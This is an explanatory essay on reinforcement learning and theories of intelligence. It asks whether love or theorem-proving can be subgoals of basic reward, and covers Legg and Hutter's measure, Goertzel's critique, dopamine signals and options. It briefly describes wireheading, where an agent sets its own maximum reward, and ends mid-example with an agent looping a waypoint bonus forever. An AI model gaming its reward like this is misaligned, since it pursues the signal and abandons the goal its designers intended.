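# Complex goals as subgoals of basic reward-seeking, and what this assumes about the mind

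## Rewards, goals and the universal measure of intelligence

Some formal theories in artificial intelligence (AI) define intelligence as success at gaining reward, a number that an agent receives at each step to indicate how well it is doing. Many of the things people care about most fit this definition badly. Someone who loves another person, or who spends ten years trying to prove a theorem, gets no outside signal that scores the attempt. One reply is that such goals are subgoals, which the agent creates as indirect ways of getting more basic rewards, such as food or relief from pain. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who complains that reward-based definitions tie intelligence to an outside signal, considers this reply and rejects it because he thinks a general theory of intelligence should not depend on strong assumptions about how a mind is built.

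Whether the reply or Goertzel's objection to it works depends a good deal on what the theories measure. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) sets out the central example, the universal intelligence measure. Its terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to gain reward.

### From goals to rewards

Legg and Hutter base their definition of intelligence on how the word is ordinarily used. In a companion survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they collected some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. In most of them, intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment. It involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and surroundings. Their informal definition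 combines these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

One definition in the survey, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, refers to skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain in life, and his examples include getting good grades and becoming an actress. A goal in this everyday sense is a state of affairs or a pattern of activity that an agent represents and steers its behaviour towards, whether or not anybody rewards it. A subgoal is a goal that an agent adopts because it expects this to help achieve another goal, as when the would-be actress takes voice lessons. James Albus includes subgoals in his AI definition, where success is "the achievement of behavioral subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal". The survey also lists Goertzel's own definition, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which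 Legg and Hutter presume he does not regard as seriously at odds with theirs.

When Legg and Hutter turn their informal definition of intelligence into mathematics, they replace the goal with reward. In each cycle of their model, the environment sends the agent a perception, made up of an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. They illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, while guesses of zero and two are each right only a quarter of the time. If the coins are strongly biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

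An agent needs some way of learning its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent could only ever have one. A tester could explain the goal in words, which works with people, but Legg and Hutter think the ability to understand language is too strong an assumption to make about agents in general. Explanation achieves little even with a dog or a cat. Reward falls between these two approaches. The agent always aims to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, such as solving a puzzle or winning a game. They compare this with animal training, where the animal may only want treats but the trainer can choose any trick to reward. The method has a drawback, which they take from research on animals. A poor result may mean that the subject could not do the task, or that it never worked out what the task was.

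So the choice of reward was an attempt to assume as little as possible about the agent. Goertzel holds the subgoal reply to much the same standard.

### Value and discounting

An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward can do badly. Legg and Hutter's example is a playground slide. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for a reward of 0. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and receives 2^(−k), where k is the cycle in which it slides. An agent that rests forever collects 1/16 in total, while one that climbs at every chance collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. A sensible agent therefore chooses by value, which is the total reward it can expect from a situation onward. The top of the slide has high value even though climbing there earns no reward.

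Comparing agents by their rewards requires deciding how much a late reward should count. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. Discounting gives a rule for such comparisons by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead, and for just over 0.004 if it is 100 steps ahead. In practice such an agent plans no more than about 20 steps ahead.

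Legg and Hutter did not want a free parameter like γ in their definition. For any planning horizon, some task needs a longer one; five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe but too few for chess. They instead admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines the relative weight of early and late reward, as in the slide example, where the rewards halve with each cycle. The bound also keeps the sums finite. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which treats a wider family of measures, shows what can happen with fewer restrictions. In one example, the reward alternates between −1 and +1 whatever the agent does, so the running total never settles and no agent has a definite value in that environment.

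### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate (including environments with an element of chance) and that respects the bound of 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The other factor, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of the environment.

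K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter number all the environments and define an environment's complexity as that of its number, so K(μ) is in effect the length of the shortest description of μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.

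The measure weights environments unequally because equal weights cannot be spread over an infinite set. It gives simpler environments more weight to credit agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. The weights add up to at most 1, and the total reward in any one environment is also at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

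To see how the sum works, suppose there are two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, pressing left at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k), and pressing right gives nothing. In the second, a press at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k) if it differs from the previous press, so the first press is never rewarded. The environments have complexities of 2 and 4 bits respectively, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. One agent always presses left. Another, the alternator, always alternates between left and right, starting with left. A third, the learner, presses left once, then keeps pressing left if that was rewarded and alternates if it was not.

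| Agent | Reward where left pays (weight 1/4) | Reward where switching pays (weight 1/16) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Alternator | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.198 |
| Learner | 1 | 1/2 | 0.281 |

The learner scores highest because it uses its first reward to find out which environment it is in. The order of the other two agents depends on the weights. If both environments had a weight of 1/4, the alternator would score 0.292 and beat the agent that always presses left.

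The real measure has the same sensitivity. K depends on the choice of reference computer, and Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can reorder agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100. Both objections concern the weights, so even a perfect set of weights would not settle the dispute about subgoals, which concerns the other factor, V.

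Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program computes K in general, but some comparisons are clear. An agent that acts at random scores poorly. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess, which is one rather complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards would outscore Deep Blue. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest score. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes AIXI as converging to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

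### Where the reward comes from

In the formula, reward always comes from the environment. The agent's actions can influence how much reward it gets, but the agent can't choose what earns reward. Suppose the alternator presses its buttons in turn because it has come to care about keeping a steady rhythm. In the environment that rewards pressing left, it misses a third of the available reward, and how well it keeps the rhythm is not counted in its score. The full set of environments includes some that reward rhythm and some that reward proofs of theorems, and an agent devoted to either would do well there because its own goal happened to match what the environment rewarded.

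Replying to critics who found the bound on total reward unrealistic, Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it seems odd for people's rewards to come from the environment. The universe does not assign rewards to particular agents. Humans interpret events as good or bad internally, as with the pain of touching something hot, so perhaps reward should be part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever and do nothing else. They suggest drug-taking as a human parallel. They think a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They include the goal system in the environment because that is simpler and suffices for their purposes.

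Singh and colleagues (2010) draw a similar boundary in reinforcement learning. They divide the environment into an external and an internal part, and all reward comes from the internal part. On this view, "outside the agent" means outside whatever makes the decisions, so the source of reward may well be inside the skull. Researchers in the field usually treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which for a person would include hunger and pain.

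No one hands out points to a person in love, but the person's own brain might generate a reward signal. A defender of reward must still explain what in the organism produces that signal and which events trigger it. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield count the design of the reward function in biological systems among the open challenges for reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour.

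### Behaviour and architecture

In the formal model, an agent is only a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Anything that fills this role counts as an agent, and Legg and Hutter's list includes a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. How the rule is implemented does not affect the score.

A cognitive architecture is the fixed structure of a mind: its parts, what each part does and how they connect. A chess program might have one part that generates possible moves and another that rates the positions they lead to. A gigantic table listing a move for every position would have a very different architecture, but if the two always made the same moves, they would have the same Υ score.

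The AI researcher R. R. Gudwin, whose definition of intelligence is otherwise close to Legg and Hutter's, thinks that tests of behaviour are insufficient and wants to examine the structures and algorithms inside the system. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every answer in a vast table, and many readers feel that such a machine has no intelligence. Legg and Hutter do not care whether a system uses a clever method or an absurdly large table, as long as it performs well across a huge range of environments. They give a similar answer to critics who complain that the definition leaves out consciousness, emotion or love, saying that these matter to intelligence only as far as they affect performance in some well-defined environment.

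The measure is so general because it does not depend on how an agent works inside, but this also limits how far it can support the view that complex goals are subgoals of basic reward-seeking. The formula has no term for the goals or subgoals an agent represents. If one agent earned its rewards by working through a long chain of subgoals and another by table look-up, they would get the same score as long as they acted alike. The claim that a person's love, or a mathematician's theorem, is a subgoal of some basic reward is about what happens between perception and action, so it needs support from outside Legg and Hutter's definition.

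## The proposal that complex goals are subgoals of basic ones

### The complaint and the reply

Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *A Formal Model of Intelligent Agents*, object that Legg and Hutter separate the mechanism that issues reward from the mechanisms the agent thinks with. They accept that this separation is normal in reinforcement learning but find it psychologically unrealistic for people and for many machines. Some intelligent human activity does not seek reward at all. When people do seek reward, they have often constructed that reward through their own thinking. The chapter's example is a woman whose goals are true love, world peace and proving interesting theorems. She defined these goals herself, and only she knows whether she has achieved them.

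Other people can verify some of these achievements. Other mathematicians can check a proof, as can a computer if someone writes the proof out formally enough, and world peace would be a public event. But other people can't settle whether the theorem was interesting by her standards, or whether the love was what she had hoped for. The complaint is therefore stronger as a point about concepts than about privacy. To tell whether she has succeeded, a judge has to understand what she means by love or by an interesting theorem, and a source of reward outside her thinking need not have either concept.

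The chapter then considers a reply that it labels "neo-Freudian", presumably because Freud traced much of what people consciously want to more primitive drives. The reply places the source of the reward signal in a part of the agent's brain separate from the part that thinks. It also treats complex goals, such as love, peace and theorems, as indirect ways of achieving the agent's "basic goals". A basic goal, such as food or relief from pain, is built into the agent and tied directly to its reward signal. A complex goal is one that the agent states in its own concepts. On this view, the agent creates complex goals in its memory by subgoaling, which is any process inside an agent that makes subgoals out of goals it already has.

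Goertzel and colleagues reject, in one sentence, the reply that complex goals are subgoals of basic ones, because of what it assumes about cognitive architecture. They prefer to treat external reward as a hypothetical test of an agent rather than as part of how the agent works. They do not argue that the reply is false of people, and their own model allows subgoals, since an agent can receive a goal from outside or derive one from other goals. Their example is a virtual dog whose external goal is to please its owner. When the owner asks it to find a cat, the dog derives the subgoal of finding the cat and searches for a procedure likely to work in its current circumstances.

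Even the measure they offer as an improvement does not let the agent define its goals. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed scoring agents by how well they achieve goals, weighting different goals and environments. In the 2014 version, the environment sends the agent symbols for its goals along with its observations. The chapter describes this as an external view of goals, natural for measuring intelligence but less so for designing a mind.

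Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, goes further and describes practical intelligent systems in general as pursuing the goals of the whole organism through subgoals. He lists survival, joy, growth and the discovery of new things among an organism's goals. If discovery is a basic goal, it is easy to explain proving theorems as a subgoal. But adding more basic goals leaves less for subgoals to explain.

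### The reply as an argument

The chapter gives the reply in two short clauses. Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In a person or an animal, some part of the brain issues a reward signal, and this part is separate from the part that thinks and decides.
2. This part issues reward only when the agent achieves a basic goal, such as eating when hungry or escaping from pain.
3. The agent chooses what to do according to the reward it can expect.
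4. The agent has a subgoaling process, which adds a new goal to its memory when that goal promises to help with a goal already there.
5. All of the agent's complex goals, including love and the proof of a theorem, come from this process.
6. Therefore, an agent that pursues a complex goal is indirectly pursuing reward, and a theory that defines intelligence as success at gaining reward describes what the agent is doing.

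Goertzel and colleagues explicitly state that reward comes from a separate source and that complex goals are subgoals of basic ones. They only imply that reward is restricted to basic goals, but their argument depends on this restriction. If the brain directly rewarded proving theorems, nobody would need subgoals to explain why the mathematician proves them.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises. A goal that came from a process serving basic goals may no longer serve them, and the agent may want something other than reward. Whether the argument works depends on which of three claims its defender makes.

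### Origin, dependence and content

According to the origin claim, every complex goal first arose as a subgoal of a basic goal, so a single complex goal with a different history would refute it. Clark Hull's drive theory, from the 1940s, similarly traced all behaviour either to primary drives such as hunger and thirst or to drives acquired by learning. Through such learning, something neutral that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding in its own right. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount that the theory had trouble explaining curiosity, because children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. A newborn hardly frames its curiosity in concepts of its own, so this does not refute the origin claim outright. But it does suggest that a list of basic goals has to include more than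 bodily needs.

The dependence claim is that a complex goal lasts only while the agent expects it to serve a basic goal. An experimenter can test this by removing the value of the basic reward and seeing whether the pursuit stops. A rat might learn to press a lever for a certain food, eat its fill of that food, and then get another chance to press the lever, which no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less than before, its pressing depended on wanting the food. The test is harder to run on people. Suppose a student takes up mathematics to win her father's praise and continues after his death. By then the work may also bring her a salary and the respect of colleagues. Her persistence would count against the claim only if all of these rewards had lost their value and she knew it.

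According to the content claim, an agent pursuing a complex goal is ultimately after reward. One way to test this is to offer the agent a shortcut. Offering the mathematician lifelong food and comfort if she gives up mathematics would test whether she is after her basic goals. Offering her a drug that produces exactly the reward signal of a finished proof would test whether she is after the signal itself. Her refusal would be some evidence against the content claim, though she might simply distrust the offer. Her acceptance would be ambiguous too. Singh and colleagues mention that animals will work enthusiastically for electrical brain stimulation even when they are not deprived of anything. This shows that a shortcut can drive behaviour once an animal has found it, but not that the animal was after such stimulation whenever it looked for food.

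A goal can fit some of the three claims and not others. A man who learned the piano to please his mother, and still plays decades after her death, has a goal that fits the origin claim but apparently not the dependence claim. A dog that loves fetching balls might slowly lose interest if no treat or praise ever followed. That would fit the dependence claim, even though on any particular throw the dog is after the ball rather than the treat or praise.

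The origin claim is probably the easiest to defend, but it does not by itself imply that an agent maximises reward. Suppose two agents can each visit either a library or a canteen on each of 100 days. The library offers a free meal for the first ten days, and the canteen offers it after that. Each meal gives a reward of 0.01, which keeps the total within Legg and Hutter's bound of 1. Both agents adopt visiting the library as a subgoal because it leads to food. One keeps going there for all 100 days and earns 0.10. The other misses a meal on day 11, switches to the canteen on day 12 and earns 0.99.

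Both agents acquired the library as a goal in the same way, but only one of them behaves like a reward maximiser. The agent that stays with the library may be very good at finding its way there through snow and around roadworks, but its score would not reflect this skill after day 10. Its history explains why it came to want the library, but on day 50 it is trying to reach the library, not to gain reward. The dependence claim has to hold at least roughly for reward to predict what an agent does, and the content claim has to hold as well if reward is also supposed to be what the agent wants.

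### Reward from inside the body

Moving the source of reward into the brain does not change reinforcement learning much, because the field already counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto point out that an agent in this sense is unlike a whole animal or robot, which consists of many such agents and other components. The boundary between agent and environment is therefore usually inside the body. A robot's motors and sensors normally count as part of the environment, as do an animal's muscles.

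Singh and colleagues redraw the usual diagram to make this clear, without changing the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In their version, the agent makes decisions, and the muscles, which are part of the animal's internal environment, turn a decision to move into a movement. They also distinguish rewards from reward signals. A reward is an object or event, such as a piece of fruit. Neurons produce the reward signal, which depends on the animal's state as well as on the fruit, so the same fruit can produce a strong signal before a meal and a weak one afterwards.

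Reinforcement learning only requires that the agent cannot set its reward at will, but the reply to Goertzel's complaint also requires that the source of reward be separate from cognition. Hunger meets both conditions, but other influences on value are less clear. Juechems and Summerfield point out that a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. They find it harder to regard moods and moral attitudes as properties of an external environment.

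A defender could answer that a vegetarian can't drop her convictions at will either, so by the test of control they do belong to the environment. This is consistent, but her convictions came from a good deal of thinking, and if they help determine her reward, then the source of reward is no longer separate from cognition.

### What dopamine neurons signal

The best-known evidence for a teaching signal inside the brain comes from dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release the chemical messenger dopamine over wide areas. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, brought together physiological work on primates with theories of learning. They concluded that the changing output of these neurons apparently signals errors in the prediction of rewarding events. Leaving out discounting, the error is

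error = reward received + value of the new situation − value of the previous situation

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice, which has a reward of 1. At first the tone has no value, so the juice produces an error of 1. If each trial raises the tone's value by half the error, that value goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the error at the juice shrinks towards 0. The monkey can't predict the tone, so the tone now produces an error of nearly 1. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error when the juice was due is close to −1.

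Dopamine neurons fit this pattern in important ways. *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) describes how these neurons respond more strongly to unpredicted rewards than to predicted ones. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning*, had already used a theoretical model to show how activity above and below a baseline could represent errors in reward prediction.

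These findings support part of the reply. The brain does seem to contain the kind of signal that reinforcement learning needs, and there is no sign that the animal sets it at will. But a prediction error differs from a reward signal, and to compute the error, the brain must get the reward term from somewhere. For bodily needs, Juechems and Summerfield plausibly suggest that it comes from the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and fatigue and sends signals to dopamine neurons. The other two terms are predictions. In the model of Montague and colleagues, these come from activity in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that thought and planning depend on. The output of the dopamine neurons therefore already mixes innate reward with what the animal has learned.

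The recordings also don't establish which events count as rewards. An experiment where a monkey works for juice can show how the brain handles a basic reward, but not that every reward is basic.

### An evaluator that cannot read a proof

Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, divides the brain in a way that closely matches the reply. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies reward signals, reflexes and bodily drives. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds its concepts and plans from experience over a lifetime.

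In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares a system that learns from reward and plans ahead to an agent with desires, plus a little demon that manipulates those desires. He argues that such an agent is generally trying to do something other than maximise the reward signal. In his account, the agent judges a plan by its current desires, and reward comes afterwards and changes the desires it will bring to its next decision. Byrnes therefore accepts something very like the internal source of reward but rejects the content claim as a general rule.

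An innate evaluator can only reward what it can detect. Sugar and heat are easy to detect, and some innate evaluators may be quite sophisticated. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines designing a songbird whose brain has a built-in algorithm for assessing its own song. Giving the bird more reward for better singing could teach it to sing better, but the bird also has to decide how to divide its time between practising and looking for food. A poor singer needs the most practice but would get the least reward for it. A single reward for good singing therefore gives the wrong incentive for deciding how much to practise, even if the algorithm assesses the song perfectly.

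It is hard to see how an innate assessor for theorems could exist. A 100-page proof with a hidden division by zero on page 80 looks almost exactly like a valid proof, and only something that understands the mathematics can tell the difference. Evolution also could not have equipped the brainstem with a template for a theorem that nobody had yet stated. The problem of the primitive evaluator is that a source of reward simple enough to be innate and separate from cognition is too simple to judge whether a person has achieved her complex goals.

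The subgoal proposal has a good answer to this. If learning can connect the idea of a valid proof to events that the evaluator detects, the evaluator does not need to understand the proof. The monkey's tone, which also has no innate value, works the same way. When a child solves problems correctly, a teacher might smile or a parent might offer a treat. After enough of this, the thought that a proof works comes to predict reward, and finishing a proof produces a positive prediction error immediately, well before anybody rewards it. In Byrnes's model, parts of the learning subsystem do this by learning to predict the steering subsystem's later signals from whatever the person is thinking about.

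But the answer gives up some of what the reply was meant to protect. The mathematician's belief that her proof is valid now triggers the signal even if the proof is invalid, so she will be just as satisfied if she overlooks the mistake on page 80. Her own cognition now determines whether she counts as having succeeded, much as Goertzel and colleagues said, and the innate part determines only how rewarding that judgement is. There is also some risk that she will deceive herself, a mild version of what Legg and Hutter's agent does when it gives itself the maximum reward and does nothing else. Something has to correct her when she is wrong. A referee might find the mistake, so that the admiration she expected never comes and the negative prediction error makes her feelings of certainty less rewarding in future. This only works while the learned predictions remain tied to basic rewards, so the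 answer depends on something like the dependence claim.

Delay causes a further difficulty. Suppose the mathematician expects a basic reward of 1 when she finishes her theorem in ten years. If she discounts by a factor of 0.999 per day, that reward is worth about 0.026 today. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth about 10^(−16). Learned predictions don't remove this problem, because the value of an early step is discounted for all the time remaining. Someone who spends ten years on a theorem must either be extraordinarily patient or find rewards along the way, which could include praise from colleagues and the pleasure of understanding. If that pleasure is innate, though, the brain is directly rewarding something quite close to the complex goal, and the theorem no longer has to derive its value from food or comfort.

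### Value computed from goals

Juechems and Summerfield approach the source of value from the other direction. Since nothing in nature awards points, an animal has to infer the value of a taste or an embrace for itself, a problem they call the "reward paradox". They suggest that the brain does so by comparing its current state with a desired state, or setpoint. Reward is then the progress that the animal makes from one moment to the next:

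reward = previous distance from the setpoint − current distance from the setpoint

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from its setpoint is 5 units. One unit of water would reduce the distance to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, while one unit of food would reduce it only to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Water is more rewarding because the animal is thirstier than it is hungry, and no outside signal is needed to establish this. Juechems and Summerfield concede that not all behaviour works this way. For instance, animals will go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, so some eating seems to be for the taste.

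So far, the theory is compatible with the idea that basic goals come first. But Juechems and Summerfield also think that people acquire new setpoints, such as for financial stability, moral worth and professional status. Their example is a high school student choosing a career. Comparing every future open to her to find the most rewarding would take an impossible amount of computation, so she decides to become a lawyer. She then aims for law school, studies for the exams that will get her there, and takes this goal into account when friends invite her out. Law school and the exams are subgoals, and steps toward becoming a lawyer produce reward. The career plays the role that food plays in the subgoal proposal.

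Some evidence from brain imaging fits this account. In an experiment by Juechems and others, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This looks like a signal of progress towards a goal. However, the experimenters chose the goal and paid participants money for pursuing it, which Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge may limit the conclusions. The study also does not address how people acquire their own setpoints.

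The theory risks becoming circular when it explains where setpoints come from. If people choose goals for the reward they expect, and reward is progress towards a goal, then neither explains the other. As a possible solution, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that immediate needs lead to simple goals, which in turn require more complex goals, and so on towards greater abstraction. This hypothesis is a form of the subgoal proposal. They think that friends and advertising also influence people's goals, and that the choice of goals is probably partly arbitrary. They acknowledge that they do not know how the brain computes goals.

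## How subgoals are made from rewards

AI researchers have had to be more explicit about where goals come from, because a program needs a definite procedure to make subgoals. Some systems reason backwards from a goal to whatever would bring it about. Others learn which situations tend to lead to reward and begin to seek them out. These procedures require quite different capacities from a cognitive architecture, and some tie subgoals much more closely to the original reward than others do.

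### Reasoning from a goal to its means

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. Its method, means-end analysis, starts by comparing the current situation with the goal and picking a difference between them. The program then looks up an operator (a type of action) that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't apply the operator yet, it adopts the subgoal of making the operator applicable and works on that subgoal in the same way.

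Newell and Simon give the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can use a telephone to tell the shop he needs one. He wants to phone the shop only because a chain of beliefs about cars, batteries and shops connects the call to getting his son to school.

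To work this way, a mind needs descriptions of its goal and its present situation that it can compare. It also needs operators with known conditions and effects, a table that links differences to operators, and a record of its unfinished goals. It doesn't need a reward signal. The General Problem Solver had none, and its users supplied the goal.

Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the 1980s, creates subgoals when it gets stuck. Soar chooses one operator after another according to rules in its memory. If no rule applies, or the rules leave two operators tied, Soar treats this as an impasse and automatically sets up the subgoal of resolving it. A mathematician who can't decide between two ways of proving a lemma might similarly stop to work out which one looks more promising. Once Soar has an answer, it drops the subgoal and stores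 a new rule, so that the same impasse needn't arise again. Soar therefore has to detect gaps in its own knowledge and suspend one task while it works on another.

Goertzel has a subgoaling process of his own. CogPrime, his design for a general AI system, starts with top-level goals from its designers and refines them by inference. Its memory holds links of the form "in this context, this procedure will probably achieve this goal". To refine a goal, the system looks for conditions that would make the goal likely, and these become subgoals that it can refine further. Goertzel and Monroe (2017), in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, treat backward inference as one case of "backward growth", in which one element of a system prompts the creation of others that could together produce it. (Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS also derives goals by working backwards.)

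Suppose Goertzel's virtual dog estimates a 0.8 chance that finding the cat will please its owner and a 0.6 chance that searching the garden will turn up the cat. If the owner cares only about whether the dog finds the cat, searching the garden has a 0.48 chance of pleasing him. The dog can choose a poor subgoal if these estimates are wrong, so an architecture of this kind needs a way to learn them and revise them when circumstances change.

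Explicit derivation matches the wording of the reply to Goertzel's complaint, but it starts from goals, whereas the reply starts from reward. Before a mind can reason from hunger to a job and from a job to a degree, it must represent hunger as something like the explicit goal of having eaten. The mathematician would also need beliefs connecting her theorem to food or comfort that are strong enough to justify ten years of work, though most mathematicians could name easier ways to get food. A defender could say that the reasoning is unconscious, which would suit the "neo-Freudian" label, but would then need evidence that it occurs.

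### Learning which situations are valuable

Temporal-difference learning does not require the agent to have any beliefs about means and ends. Sutton described the method in 1988, and it uses the prediction error that dopamine neurons appear to signal. With discounting included, the error is

error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the previous situation

and after each step the agent adds a fraction of the error, the learning rate, to the value of the situation it has just left.

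Suppose an agent always passes from A to B and then receives a reward of 1, which ends the trial. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the values of A and B both start at 0. On the first pass, the step from A to B produces no error, because B has no value yet. The reward after B produces an error of 1, which raises B to 0.5. On the second pass, the step from A to B produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so A rises to 0.225. The reward now produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so B rises to 0.75. With more passes, B approaches 1 and A approaches 0.9.

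The agent has never been rewarded at A, but it will now choose A over somewhere with no value. Hull's learned drives work in much the same way. In temporal-difference learning, if the reward disappears, the error at B turns negative and B loses value first, then A loses value one pass later. This kind of learning needs a reward signal, a way of telling situations apart, a stored value for each situation and a rule for updating the values. Many animals plausibly have all of these.

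However, the agent has only attached a number to A. It may not represent A as something to achieve, and it may have no plan for getting there from an unfamiliar place. Whether A counts as a subgoal depends on how the agent uses the number. An agent has a goal in the sense defined earlier if it looks ahead and steers towards A. An agent that has only learned to turn left at a certain corner behaves as if it had a goal, but may not represent one.

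The agent also has to reach a situation before it can learn that situation's value in this way, and the mathematician has never proved her theorem. Function approximation can help. The agent describes each situation by a list of features and learns a weight for each feature instead of a value for each situation. If the feature "I have found a valid proof" has acquired a weight of 0.6 from years of school exercises, then a proof of a new theorem gets 0.6 from that feature the first time she imagines it. This makes the reply more plausible for complex goals, provided the architecture already has a feature for valid proofs. The learning rule only adjusts the weights, so the origin of such features still needs an explanation.

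Value also spreads slowly. In the simple version above, it moves back one situation per pass, so the first situation in a chain of 100 keeps a value of 0 until the hundredth pass. Researchers have faster versions, but a long project still involves far too many small steps for an agent to evaluate them one at a time.

### Treating a course of action as one choice

In 1999, Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options, a way of grouping steps together. Each option has a condition for where it can start, a policy that chooses the actions while it runs, and a condition for when it stops. An option for going to the kitchen might start anywhere in the house, steer the agent through the hall and stop at the kitchen door. The agent selects the whole option as a single choice and chooses again when it stops. An ordinary action is an option that lasts for one step.

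With options, a reward that is 100 steps away may be only five choices away, so value can spread back to the start in a few passes. The agent can also learn a model that predicts where an option will end and how much reward the agent will collect along the way, and then use it to plan a route room by room instead of step by step. The architecture must therefore run a policy as a unit, keep track of which option is active and learn at more than one timescale.

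An option becomes a subgoal only if something gives it an aim. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) describe the usual sequence, in which the agent takes on a subtask, learns an option that solves it, learns a model of the option, and then plans with the model. Finding the subtask is the hard part, because the number of possible options is immense.

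In many systems, designers choose the subtasks, so the agent doesn't form its own subgoals. MAXQ, a method from 2000, divides the value of a task into the value of each subtask and the value of completing the task after that subtask. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists MAXQ among the early methods that make long tasks easier only when the division into subtasks is meaningful.

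The option-critic method starts with random options and adjusts their policies and stopping conditions to increase the main reward, without giving any option a task of its own. When Sutton and colleagues tested it in a small simulated building, it rarely produced four distinct, useful options, and some of the options looked random in most places. They attribute part of the poor result to how they used the method, because it learns accurate values only for places the agent often visits, whereas their planner sampled every place equally. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that reward alone will divide a task into sensible parts.

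### When a subgoal stays faithful to its reward

A subgoal is faithful if pursuing it leads the agent to do what would be best by the original reward. A well-meant bonus can easily break this connection. Suppose a goal worth 1 is eight steps away and the discount factor is 0.9. A reward on the first step counts in full, so the goal is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.478, at the start. The first step towards the goal leads to a waypoint, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.15 each time the agent enters it. An agent that passes the waypoint once and reaches the goal gets

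0.15 + 0.478 = 0.628

But the agent could also step back and enter the waypoint again, collecting the bonus on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on without end. This is worth

0.15 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ...) = 0.15 / 0.19 = 0.789

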